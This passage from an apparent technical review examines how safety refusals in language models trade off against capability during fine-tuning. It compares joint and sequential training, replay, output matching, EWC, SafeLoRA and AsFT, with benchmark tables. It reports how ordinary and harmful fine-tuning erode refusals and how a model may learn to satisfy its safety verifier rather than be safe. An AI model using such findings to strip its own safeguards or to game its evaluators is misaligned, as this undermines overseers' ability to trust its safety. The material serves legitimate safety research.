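| 0% | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every row lies on the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other available model can beat on one loss without doing worse on the other. The mixing ratio determines where on the frontier a model lands. A developer who cares nine times as much about capability as about safety would calculate a weighted loss of 0.09 for the 10% row and 0.25 for the 50% row, and so would prefer the 10% point on the frontier.

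Sequential training can reach the same points as joint training in this example. Safety training after capability training moves *w* from 1 towards 0, and stopping at 0.5 gives the 50% row. In a model with many weights, the path from one minimum towards the other can leave the frontier, and some jointly trained model will then have lower values of both losses.

The two goals conflict in this example because they share a single weight. If each loss had its own weight, joint training could bring both losses to zero. The frontier would shrink to one point, and the ratio would affect only how quickly each loss fell. A frontier can also have a dent. In that case, as the ratio changes, the minimum of the weighted sum jumps from one side of the dent to the other, and no ratio produces a model in between.

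*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) compares training mixtures with 0%, 15% and 100% safety data. It treats the 100% mixture as an upper bound on safety that would probably impair general performance, and the 15% mixture as closer to how developers train real products. The three mixtures had 60,000, about 35,000 and about 5,500 examples, so the amount of training changed along with the ratio.

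### Bounds on the trade-off

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, derived limits on what a developer gives up under two strategies. With a loss constraint, the developer minimises the capability loss while keeping the loss on a safety dataset below a set level. They solve this by minimising a weighted sum of the two losses, which amounts to joint training. With a parameter constraint, the developer uses no safety data and keeps the weights within a distance ε of the aligned model's.

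The bounds cover how far the model's capability loss and safety loss are above their lowest possible values. The safety gap is defined on the data originally used to align the model. Someone who fine-tunes another company's model often lacks that data and has to use a substitute.

In joint training, one part of the bound on the safety gap shrinks in proportion to 1/ρ. The other parts grow as the substitute's prompts and answers differ more from the originals, and no value of ρ removes them. The substitute data's similarity to the original therefore matters even when a developer gives safety a very high weight.

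The capability gap is at most

ρ Σ *D*(*x*) KL(μ<sub>safe</sub>(*x*) ‖ μ<sub>cap</sub>(*x*))

where the sum runs over prompts *x* that occur in both datasets, which the paper calls context overlap. *D*(*x*) is the prompt's share of the safety data, and the KL divergence compares the safety answers to it with the capability answers. Suppose 1% of the safety prompts also occur in the capability data and the divergence on each is 2. With ρ = 1, joint training raises the capability loss by at most 0.02.

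If no prompt occurs in both datasets, the bound is zero for every ρ. Taken literally, the bound then implies that joint training does not reduce capability and that output conflict is the only conflict left.

This result depends on a strong assumption by Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues that the model can reproduce the ideal answers in each dataset. Their proof requires a single model that gives the capability answers on every capability prompt and the safety answers on all other prompts. This leaves out conflict caused by limited capacity or by prompts too similar for the model to tell apart. They also assume that training finds the exact minimum.

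Another weakness of the safety bound is that it requires a limit on how improbable any answer can be. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.3, the answer's log-probability is about −240. The constants in the bound could therefore be so large that we can conclude little from it about a real model.

The team's experiments support the general pattern but involve no refusals. The team trained the Llama-2-7B base model on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers from GPT-4, which served as the safety data. They then fine-tuned the model with different substitutes for Orca. Two of these, Alpaca and Alpaca-GPT-4, have the same prompts, but only Alpaca-GPT-4 has answers from GPT-4. It preserved the original behaviour better, which fits the bound on data similarity.

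Fine-tuning on code edits gave a smaller capability gap than fine-tuning on Alpaca, whose prompts resemble Orca's. The team attributes this to lower context overlap. But the theorem defines overlap as identical prompts, while the experiment compared datasets on similar topics. The result suggests that similar prompts can also cause conflict, which is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

The parameter constraint kept the safety gap small in these tests but left a larger capability gap than joint training. In the theory, limiting parameter movement to ε raises the safety loss by at most ε times its steepest slope near the aligned model. The capability loss falls by at least |*g*|²/(2*K*), where *g* is the capability gradient at the start and *K* is an upper bound on the curvature. This capability bound can hold only if ε is large enough to allow a step of length |*g*|/*K*.

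### What happened when Tülu 3 lost its safety data

*Tulu 3* (2024), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, provides some of the most direct evidence that joint training can work. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on a single mixture of 939,344 prompts covering knowledge, mathematics, code, conversation and safety. About 111,000 (12%) were safety prompts, some harmful and some harmless. The team then retrained the 8B model several times, leaving out one part of the mixture each time.

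The table gives scores in percent. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and "other skills" is the average score on the eleven non-safety benchmarks, including GSM8K and IFEval.

| Training data | GSM8K | IFEval | Other skills | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 76.2 | 72.8 | 57.1 | 93.1 |
| Without safety data | 76.9 | 71.0 | 56.5 | 74.7 |
| Without mathematics data | 64.1 | 70.6 | 55.0 | 93.5 |
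| Without WildChat | 75.8 | 70.1 | 55.6 | 95.2 |

Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18 points and left the other skills almost unchanged. If safety training had been weakening those skills, their scores should have risen. Removing the mathematics data similarly lowered the GSM8K score by 12 points and raised safety by only 0.4. The clearest sign of competition is that removing WildChat, a set of 100,000 real conversations, raised safety by 2.1 points.

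The differences in other skills are too small to show that safety data helps them. Five runs of the full mixture with different random seeds gave overall averages between 59.8 and 60.1, and the ablation has only one run per row. The ablation also has no separate score for over-refusal, although the team says including harmless prompts as a contrast helped prevent it.

The 12% share probably overstates the weight on safety, because the team summed the loss over tokens instead of averaging it within each example, so a long mathematical solution counts for more than a short refusal. They first trained specialist models to estimate the best attainable score on each skill, then adjusted the general mixture to approach those scores. The ablation therefore shows that safety data did little harm to other skills in a well-adjusted mixture, but it doesn't show that the joint model matched every specialist.

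Both models' safety scores fell in the later stages. The 8B model's score fell from 93.1% to 87.2% after DPO, even though that stage included safety prompts, and then to 85.5% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The 70B model's score fell from 94.4% to 89.0% and then to 88.3% over the same stages. Mixing the data in supervised fine-tuning doesn't guarantee the same balance under another training method.

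The institute used a similar sequence of stages for *Olmo 3* (2025). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) copied its supervised and DPO stages and lists safety data in both. One safety dataset, CoCoNot, supplied 10,957 of the 2.1 million supervised examples and 2,203 of the 150,000 DPO pairs. This shows that joint mixtures remained in use, but not whether they work better than other schedules.

### The case against training in sequence

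In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that sequential training is suboptimal. They study supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and measure each schedule by how far a weighted sum of the two losses, evaluated at the final weights, exceeds its minimum.

They prove that for some datasets, sequential training leaves a gap that never closes, however long each stage lasts. The second stage keeps moving the weights towards its own minimum, which undoes progress made in the first. In the one-weight example, too, full safety training after capability training ends at *w* = 0, where the equally weighted sum is 0.5, while joint training reaches 0.25.

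The proof shows that such datasets exist, but not that they are typical. It applies to a simplified model in which training changes only the output layer. The performance measure also favours joint training, because it is the same sum that joint training minimises. The result does not cover developers who stop the second stage early or replay old examples.

Computing both losses at every step uses more memory and time, so the team designed two methods that need less of both. ALRIGHT picks one loss at random for each step, with a fixed probability that sets the balance between them. Averaged over many steps, this gives the weighted sum, and the team proves that the gap from the optimum shrinks towards zero as training continues. MAXRIGHT measures how far each loss is above its own minimum, multiplies each gap by its weight, and takes a step to reduce the loss with the larger weighted gap.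 This method can reach points inside a dent in the frontier, which minimising a weighted sum cannot.

The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with LoRA. The supervised data was Alpaca with answers from GPT-4, and the preference data came from Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. Each cell in the table gives MMLU accuracy and then the win rate, both in percent. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's response to a baseline response.

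| Method | More supervised training | Equal | More DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 / 57.2 | 72.8 / 65.6 | 72.7 / 59.4 |
| Weighted sum | 73.5 / 81.9 | 73.4 / 84.2 | 72.3 / 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 / 88.3 | 72.7 / 85.8 | 75.5 / 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 / 86.6 | 73.4 / 86.1 | 74.2 / 83.8 |

The weighted sum beat sequential training on win rate by 19 to 29 points. The MMLU results are mixed. Sequential training scored higher than MAXRIGHT in the first column and slightly higher than ALRIGHT in the second, although the team writes that these two methods consistently beat the baselines. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), which surveys such results, classifies the forgetting in this study as low, at about 2% on MMLU.

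These experiments support joint training as a way to balance two objectives, but they don't settle the dispute about refusal. Both datasets train the model to be helpful, and only part of the preference data concerns harm. The comparison also doesn't measure ASR or over-refusal.

### When the data is at fault

Two models trained on the same joint schedule can differ in safety because of their data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces safety losses to particular training examples and removes those examples, producing a filtered dataset called SafeTulu. On Qwen 3 1.7B, this filtering lowered the success rate of GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a harmful prompt, from 47.7% to 37.0%. Removing random examples instead raised it to 52.0%, so the choice of examples mattered.

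Accuracy on IFEval also rose, from 37.2% to 46.1%, but removing data at random raised it to 45.2%, so the filter probably explains only the safety gain. Still, a developer who had seen only the original 47.7% might have blamed the joint schedule for a problem in the data.

Weak generalisation can also look like conflict. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, a later model in the Olmo 3 family. The model gave no harmful answers to 200 harmful prompts in English, but its ASR was 13.7% when the prompts were translated into other languages. It had evidently learned to refuse these requests in English, but the refusals did not fully generalise to the other languages.

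To widen the coverage, Neuwinger and colleagues replaced the harmful phrase in a prompt with a blank, translated the rest, and filled the blank with harmful or harmless terms. The harmless versions should stop a model from treating the shared wording as a sign of danger. In their training tests, the data improved models' resistance to attacks and reduced over-refusal across languages. However, human raters agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so some of the supposed over-refusal may be reasonable caution.

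In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) changed both the format of the data and when the model trains on it. They trained base models on safety and general tasks together, before any instruction tuning. For each prompt, the base model wrote a document setting out the goal, relevant knowledge, constraints, possible consequences and best course of action, followed by a reasoning trace and an answer. A larger model then filtered the results. The shared format should let the model use the same reasoning for a mathematics problem and a dangerous request.

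On Qwen3-8B, this training lowered average ASR from 25.4% to 4.9% and raised the general score from 70.3% to 77.1%. The smaller models' general scores rose even more, from 29.8% to 58.6% for the 1.7B model.

These gains show that a single joint stage can improve both capability and safety, but not that the safety data caused the capability gain. The base model used for comparison had not yet learned to answer questions in a chat format, and much of the new data consisted of worked answers to general tasks. Training on the general half alone would show how the safety half affected capability. The safety averages cover only harmful requests and jailbreaks, so they would not reflect a rise in over-refusal.

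### SafeWork-R1: capability first, then both

Some developers combine joint and sequential training. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a model that Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory built from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that takes both text and images. Training had these steps:

1. supervised fine-tuning on long worked reasoning;
2. reinforcement learning on general capability alone;
3. reinforcement learning on safety, values and general capability together;
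4. reinforcement learning that favours shorter reasoning, again with general, safety and values data;
5. reinforcement learning on using a search engine and reporting confidence accurately.

The lab trained for capability first because it had observed that training on complex tasks after safety training makes the model less safe. It also expected a more capable model to understand risky requests better. Keeping capability tasks in the third step should protect the new skills, much as replay does.

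The reward in that step is a weighted sum of scores for attention to relevant parts of the image, helpfulness, output format and success on the particular task. A separate model called the safety verifier judges responses to safety prompts. The lab trained it to recognise unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe answers, so refusing everything should not earn a high reward.

| Benchmark (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | SafeWork-R1 |
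|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench, safe responses | 70.4 | 92.0 |
| SIUO, safe responses | 38.2 | 90.5 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts accepted | 91.2 | 99.2 |
| Average of five reasoning benchmarks | 61.2 | 68.9 |
| IFEval | 86.3 | 74.9 |

Safety and reasoning improved together, and the model did not achieve this by refusing more. The XSTest score is somewhat inflated because it also counts partial refusals if they are safe. The drop of more than 11 points on IFEval matters, although the lab says there was no significant drop.

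SafeWork-R1 also resisted more jailbreaks. In attacks over several turns, 90.2% of its responses were harmless, compared with 60.6% for the original model. But the same safety verifier supplied rewards during training and scored this test, so the model may partly have learned to give answers that the verifier scores as safe. The lab's manual review found some harmful answers that the verifier had not given high harmfulness scores.

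The lab repeated most of the recipe on other models. It skipped the first step for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B because that model had already been trained on worked reasoning. The model's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 21.8% to 0.5%. Its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 67.1% to 74.2%, while its score on Math-500, an easier mathematics test, fell from 93.2% to 91.8%.

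None of these results isolates the effect of the schedule. They compare the original models with the finished ones, which also differ in data, rewards and training algorithms. The lab also compared versions with and without the objective that favours short reasoning, and found that those with it were safer, but this doesn't show whether the order of training matters. It reports no run that swaps the capability and joint stages, or that trains on everything together from the start.

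### A computer-use agent: both first, then capability

*Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, September 2026) uses the opposite order for SCOPE, an agent that operates a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Training starts with supervised learning on capability and safety, then moves to reinforcement learning on capability alone.

The researchers first generated ordinary computer tasks, each with a program that checks whether the agent succeeded. They then added a hazard to some of the tasks, such as a deceptive pop-up or an imitation website, but kept the goal and the success check the same, so an agent had to avoid the hazard and still finish the task. The final dataset had 2,199 successful runs on ordinary tasks, 460 runs in which the agent avoided a hazard and finished, and 81 refusals of harmful requests or of tasks with no safe solution.

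The team trained Qwen3.5-9B on all 2,740 examples together. In the second stage, the agent attempted each of 961 new capability tasks eight times. The reward did not measure safety, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

The table shows success on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks, and attack avoidance on OS-BLIND, where harmless-looking instructions can lead to harm. Attack avoidance is 100% minus the attack success rate (ASR), so higher is better in both columns. The middle five rows show supervised runs with the same number of training steps.

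| Training | OSWorld | Attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5-9B | 41.8 | 5.0 |
| Capability only | 49.0 | 6.7 |
| Capability and hazard avoidance | 53.2 | 13.0 |
| Capability and refusals | 48.5 | 67.7 |
| Capability and more refusals | 43.2 | 66.7 |
| All three kinds | 49.7 | 66.3 |
| All three, then capability reinforcement learning | 54.2 | 64.3 |

The joint model did as well on ordinary tasks as the capability specialist and avoided about ten times as many attacks. This is good evidence that adding a small amount of safety data doesn't have to reduce capability. Most of the safety gain came from the 81 refusals, which made up 3% of the examples. Without them, attack avoidance fell from 66.3% to 13.0%.

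More safety data was not always better. Replacing the hazard examples with additional refusals left attack avoidance about the same but lowered OSWorld success to 43.2%. The mixture with fewer refusals did better on both measures, so the change reduced capability without improving safety. A developer who had tried only the mixture with more refusals might have concluded that safety and capability conflict.

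Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the safety measure only records whether the agent completed something harmful, so an agent that refuses, finds a safe route or fails scores the same. The joint model probably didn't get its safety result by failing at tasks in general, because its OSWorld scores are high, but the results don't measure how often it avoided harm while still helping the user. Differences of a point or two on OSWorld could also easily be due to chance.

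Reinforcement learning on capability then raised OSWorld success by 4.5 points and lowered attack avoidance by 2 points. The drop was small, perhaps partly because the learning rate, or step size, was one-fifteenth of that in supervised training. A longer run might have caused a larger drop, and the team limits its claim to the length of training it tested.

The ablations isolate the effect of the data but not of the schedule, because every supervised run used a single stage. Testing the schedule would require three runs on the same 2,740 examples for the same number of steps, one with capability data first, one with safety data first and one with everything mixed. Two more runs, one with safety tasks during reinforcement learning and one without, would show whether leaving those tasks out caused the two-point drop in attack avoidance.

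## Capability training after safety training

Kang and colleagues ended their agent's training with capability data alone. Anyone who adapts a released chat model follows a similar order, because the developer has already done the safety tuning.

### What later training erases

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned two released chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on three harmless tasks in sequence: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. For each task they trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter on 5,000 examples and merged it into the weights before starting the next. They ran all six task orders.

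The attack success rate (ASR) on 240 harmful requests from HarmBench rose in every order, on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Llama also refused far fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench-hard, a set of difficult prompts of this kind, fell from 72.4% to 12.3%. Part of the change was therefore a general shift towards answering.

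The damage from one task depended on what came before it. When Llama was trained on science questions first, its ASR rose only to 10.4%, but the two orders that ended with science questions finished at an average of 47.7%. A later task sometimes undid part of the damage. In one order, training on code last lowered Mistral's ASR from 72.9% to 57.9%. Training on only one kind of task also eroded safety. Three successive batches of code raised ASR by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 for Llama.

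*SafeAnchor* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-2-7B-Chat, whose safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6 as it learned three domains with ordinary LoRA. A combination of remedies kept the score at 85.2 and domain performance within 1.3 points of ordinary LoRA. These runs show that capability training after safety training is risky, but they don't establish that the reverse order is safer.

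Some apparent losses of safety are measurement errors. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, and its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But in a checkpoint they inspected, the model had mostly stopped writing sentences and was answering harmful questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard 3 classified many of these meaningless replies as unsafe.

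### Replay, output matching and weight constraints

Researchers have tried three remedies. Replay mixes safety examples into the capability data, so the model keeps training on refusals. Output matching, a form of distillation, penalises the model when its predictions drift from those of a frozen copy of the original. A weight constraint restricts how the weights can change and usually needs no safety data during capability training.

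A classic weight constraint is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which adds the penalty

(λ/2) Σ *F*ᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ<sup>safe</sup>)²

to the capability loss. Here θᵢ<sup>safe</sup> is the value of weight *i* after safety tuning, *F*ᵢ is its entry on the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the earlier two-weight example, where *F* is 100 for *x* and 1 for *y*, the penalty with λ = 1 is exactly the safety loss. In a real model, EWC ignores the off-diagonal entries, so it can miss a sensitive direction that combines many weights.

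Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared methods of all three kinds. They first trained the Llama-2-7B base model on 5,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless prompts paired with answers, then fine-tuned it on a task. The table shows results for school mathematics and code, in percent.

| Method | Maths ASR | Maths score | Code ASR | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
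| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Output matching on safety prompts | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| Hidden-state matching on task prompts | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| Gradient projection with stored safety examples | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

EWC did badly on both tasks. It left ASR high after mathematics training and lost more than half of the coding score. The projection method, which is the one-sided gradient surgery described earlier, did very well here. But when 10% of the mathematics data was harmful, its ASR rose to 16.6%, compared with 2.3% for output matching on safety prompts.

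Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only in the runs with harmful data. After mathematics training, the model refused 1.3% of harmless prompts with ordinary fine-tuning, 14.4% with output matching on safety prompts and 3.0% with output matching on task prompts. Matching on task prompts looks like the best compromise, but its results are doubtful. Its attack success rates (ASRs) in the main results are identical with and without harmful data on all three tasks, possibly because of a copying error. Its ASR also rose to 55.6% when harmful examples made up 20% of the mathematics data.

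### Separating replay from output matching

A safety example can supply two training signals. Its written answer can serve as a target, and so can the original model's predictions along that answer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated them with the loss

*L* = CE<sub>task</sub> + β CE<sub>safety</sub> + α MSE<sub>safety</sub>

CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning. The first term trains the model on the task, and the second trains it on the written answers to the safety prompts. MSE is the mean squared difference between the new model's logits and the original's on the safety examples. Logits are the raw scores a model gives each possible next token.

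They set α and β each to 0 or 1, giving four conditions. Every replay run added the same 500 safety examples to the 5,000 task examples at each stage. The safety examples consisted of 350 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 150 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts paired with helpful answers. They kept only harmful prompts that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered.

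The table shows results after all three tasks, averaged over three of the six orders. The last two columns for each model are over-refusal rates. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Mistral ASR | OR-Bench-hard | XSTest | Llama ASR | OR-Bench-hard | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Tasks only | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
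| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Output matching | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

On Mistral, supervised replay left the attack success rate 51.1 points below the original model's, but over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard was 53.4 points higher. With output matching, the attack success rate was only 5.4 points lower than the original's and over-refusal 5.1 points higher. Output matching prevented the damage from task training but left the model almost as unsafe as the original.

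Llama began with a low ASR and very high over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard, so neither could get much worse under replay. The difference between supervised replay and output matching is clearer on XSTest, where supervised replay raised Llama's over-refusal from 4.8% to 24.9% and output matching left it nearly unchanged at 4.5%.

Using both losses modestly reduced Mistral's over-refusal but lost some of its safety gain. It worked better on Llama, where ASR stayed near 1% and over-refusal on XSTest was less than half that of supervised replay alone. Averaged over all six orders, ASR with both losses was 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama. On harmful prompts from OR-Bench, however, Llama's ASR was 4.7%, slightly above the original 4.1%.

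Supervised replay seems to have preserved Mistral's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones during task training, while making it refuse much more readily. The researchers also recorded refusals of 60 harmful OR-Bench prompts, which allows a rough calculation of *d′*, a measure of this ability, with OR-Bench-hard as the harmless set. It was 1.7 for the original model, 0.7 after task training alone, 1.9 with supervised replay, 1.4 with output matching and 1.3 with both. With so few harmful prompts, the differences among the three remedies are uncertain.

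None of the remedies noticeably hurt the new skills. Mistral's code score, which measures similarity to the correct code, rose from 9.8 to between 53.2 and 54.1 in all four conditions. This is evidence against a strong conflict between refusal and these particular skills. However, replay led to over-refusal.

Making half of the 500 safety examples harmless lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard by 11 to 15 points in two training orders on Mistral, but raised ASR by 1 to 6 points. This resembles the effect of the ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues added to VLGuard.

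The contrast between the two losses also held with other random seeds and in one order on Gemma-2-9B. A control run with the same batches and number of updates, but no safety losses, had an average ASR within 3.3 points of task-only training. The study did not vary the number of replay examples, nor did it test attacks optimised against the finished models. Automated judges produced all its safety scores.

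### Teaching refusals and keeping old behaviour

Suppose the original model refuses a certain harmful prompt with probability 0.7, and task training lowers this to 0.4. Output matching and supervised replay both raise it again. Output matching stops at 0.7, where the two models agree, and would lower the probability if it reached 0.9. Supervised replay still has a loss of −log 0.7, or about 0.36, at that point, so it keeps pushing the probability towards 1.

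Supervised replay can make a model refuse more than it did originally, even when it already refused every harmful prompt in the replay set. This happens because supervised replay trains the model to refuse those prompts with certainty, and the effect spreads to other prompts. Output matching instead trains the model to reproduce the original model's uncertainty along with its refusals.

Output matching is only as safe as the model it copies. In the study by Alssum and colleagues, that model had just been safety-tuned on the same kind of data, which helps explain an ASR of 0.5%. Mistral, with an original ASR of 52.1%, was a much less safe model to copy. The copied model also has to stay frozen. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), repeatedly training a model on its own outputs weakened its safety, even with harmless data.

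A developer can apply the two losses to different prompts. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a method for teaching Qwen3-8B to refuse certain political requests. The method uses cross-entropy on the prompts the model should learn to refuse, and trains the model to match a frozen copy of the original on harmless prompts. Because the matching applies only to harmless prompts, it doesn't hold back the new refusals.

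Matching can also focus on particular tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that a uniform matching penalty was either too weak to preserve refusals or so strong that it blocked learning. The researchers identified tokens that a safety-tuned Qwen model favoured much more than its base version did on harmful prompts, such as "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the scores of 50 such tokens in the base model cut its ASR from 33.5% to 0.5%, whereas raising the scores of 50 random tokens gave 35.0%. Their method therefore matches the safety-tuned model mainly on these tokens. The 0.5% was measured only on harmful prompts, and making "cannot" more likely on all prompts would probably also increase over-refusal.

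Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tracked a refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful and harmless prompts. On Mistral, the cosine between the final and original directions was 0.74 after task training alone, with an ASR of 69.6%. After supervised replay, the cosine was similar, at 0.72, but the ASR was only 1.0%. Output matching kept the cosine at 0.98, with an ASR of 46.7%. How far an internal direction has moved is therefore a poor guide to safety, which further weakens Lee and colleagues' argument from changes in hidden states.

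### Projecting the update with SafeLoRA

*Safe LoRA* (2024) introduced a method, usually written SafeLoRA, that edits a LoRA update after training and needs no safety data. It starts from the difference between the weights of a chat model and those of its base version:

*V* = *W*<sub>aligned</sub> − *W*<sub>base</sub>

In the version that Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested, SafeLoRA computes *P* = *VV*ᵀ/‖*V*‖ for each weight matrix, where ‖*V*‖ is the overall size of *V*. If the cosine between the update Δ*W* and *P*Δ*W* is at or below a threshold τ, *P*Δ*W* replaces the update. Otherwise the update stays the same.

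The method assumes that *V* represents safety, but a chat model also differs from its base version in many other ways, such as following instructions. *P* also isn't a true projection, which would leave unchanged any update that already lies in the right direction. If *V* were the single number 0.1, *P* would be 0.1²/0.1 = 0.1 and would shrink every update to a tenth of its size.

With τ = 0.5, SafeLoRA lowered Llama's average ASR after the three tasks from 38.3% to 20.3%, still well above the original model's 5.8%. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. The same threshold did not help Mistral, whose average ASR was 72.4% with SafeLoRA and 69.6% without it. For one task order, raising τ to 1.0 lowered Mistral's ASR from 77.5% to 50.4%, close to the original model's. That setting replaces essentially every update, so it may have worked by undoing much of the training. The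 researchers did not measure task performance after projection or tune the threshold for each model, so SafeLoRA can't be compared fairly with replay from these results.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues chose the training settings for each method by task accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary LoRA reached 68.5% on school mathematics with 6.9% harmful answers, and SafeLoRA reached 67.8% with 3.2%. The safest SafeLoRA version had only 2.5% harmful answers but lost most of the skill gained in training, with an accuracy of 49.7% compared with 45.9% before training.

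Results on other tasks and models were mixed. On mathematics, SafeLoRA made Qwen-3-8B more accurate and safer. After training on science questions, the most accurate SafeLoRA version of the same model gave harmful answers 9.7% of the time, compared with 5.7% for ordinary LoRA. *CSULoRA* (2026) edits updates more gently, keeping the part inside the estimated safety directions and gradually shrinking the rest.

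### AsFT and the alignment direction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the same weight difference during training. They split the update into a part along the alignment direction and a part perpendicular to it, and minimise

*L* = *L*<sub>task</sub> + λ ‖Δ*W*<sub>perpendicular</sub>‖²

The penalty discourages perpendicular movement during training, so the model may learn to do the task another way, whereas SafeLoRA removes that movement only after training. The team argues that a safety-tuned model is in a "narrow safety basin", where it can move far along the alignment direction but quickly becomes unsafe if it moves perpendicular to it. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the tolerated distance was 0.129 along the alignment direction and 0.010 along a direction learned from harmful data.

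The main test used Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained on 1,000 examples for classifying news articles. The table shows the results, in percent, for training data that was entirely harmless and data that was 10% harmful.

| Method | Harmful answers, harmless data | Accuracy | Harmful answers, 10% harmful data | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.4 | 82.9 | 17.6 | 84.3 |
| SafeLoRA | 2.4 | 82.9 | 5.6 | 81.2 |
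| AsFT | 1.6 | 83.0 | 4.0 | 84.3 |

With 10% harmful data, AsFT cut harmful answers from 35.5% to 6.9% on average across four tasks, while SafeLoRA cut them to 14.5%. AsFT also had the highest average task score and produced the fewest harmful answers on each of the four models tested. These are good results against harmful training data, but they provide little evidence about ordinary capability training, because the harmless news data did almost no damage in the first place. Yang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

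The explanation is less convincing than the results. Almost any update to millions of weights, even a random one, is nearly perpendicular to a single alignment direction, yet earlier work that the team builds on found that small random changes to the weights leave a model safe. Being perpendicular therefore can't be what makes an update dangerous.

If the method treats alignment as a single direction, its penalty is close to a plain penalty on the size of the whole update. One of the team's tests fits this reading. Penalising only the part of the update along the alignment direction left harmful answers common at every penalty strength, as expected if that part were tiny. The team did not compare the method with a plain size penalty, so it is unclear how much the direction matters. The account also conflicts with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that removing the part of an update along the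 main alignment directions reduced harmfulness.

### Introducing the data earlier

A developer can also prepare a model for later fine-tuning before releasing it. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained small language models in three stages: pretraining on general web text, post-training on a target dataset, and fine-tuning on a different dataset. In some runs, they mixed part or all of the target data into pretraining. The target dataset contained either texts about music or instructions with answers, and the fine-tuning stage used chemistry, music or instruction data.

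In the clearest test, models with 135 million parameters were trained on music and then on chemistry. Seeing more of the music data during pretraining made almost no difference to the loss on music right after post-training, because every model was trained until it stopped improving. But after the chemistry stage, the models that had seen more music data in pretraining had forgotten less about music. So two models can perform equally well at release but differ in how much they forget during later training.

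The models with early exposure had also trained on more music data in total, so the team ran another test in which every model trained on each music example once, either during pretraining or post-training. Moving more examples into pretraining made the model worse at music before the chemistry stage and better after it. They conclude that the best split lies between the extremes, but they also report that retention kept improving as more data moved earlier. A middle split is therefore best only for a developer who also cares about performance on release.

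The explanation for this effect uses a two-layer linear network, in which the strength of each feature is a product *ab* of one weight from each layer. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if both are zero, neither can grow. Without early exposure, features that only the target data uses stay at zero, and post-training has to alter features that other tasks share. With early exposure, the features specific to the target data start to grow, and later training doesn't change them because its inputs never activate them.

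It is unclear whether refusal could benefit in this way. Harmless requests about killing a Python process share words, and probably internal features, with harmful requests, so capability training may well activate the features that refusal depends on.

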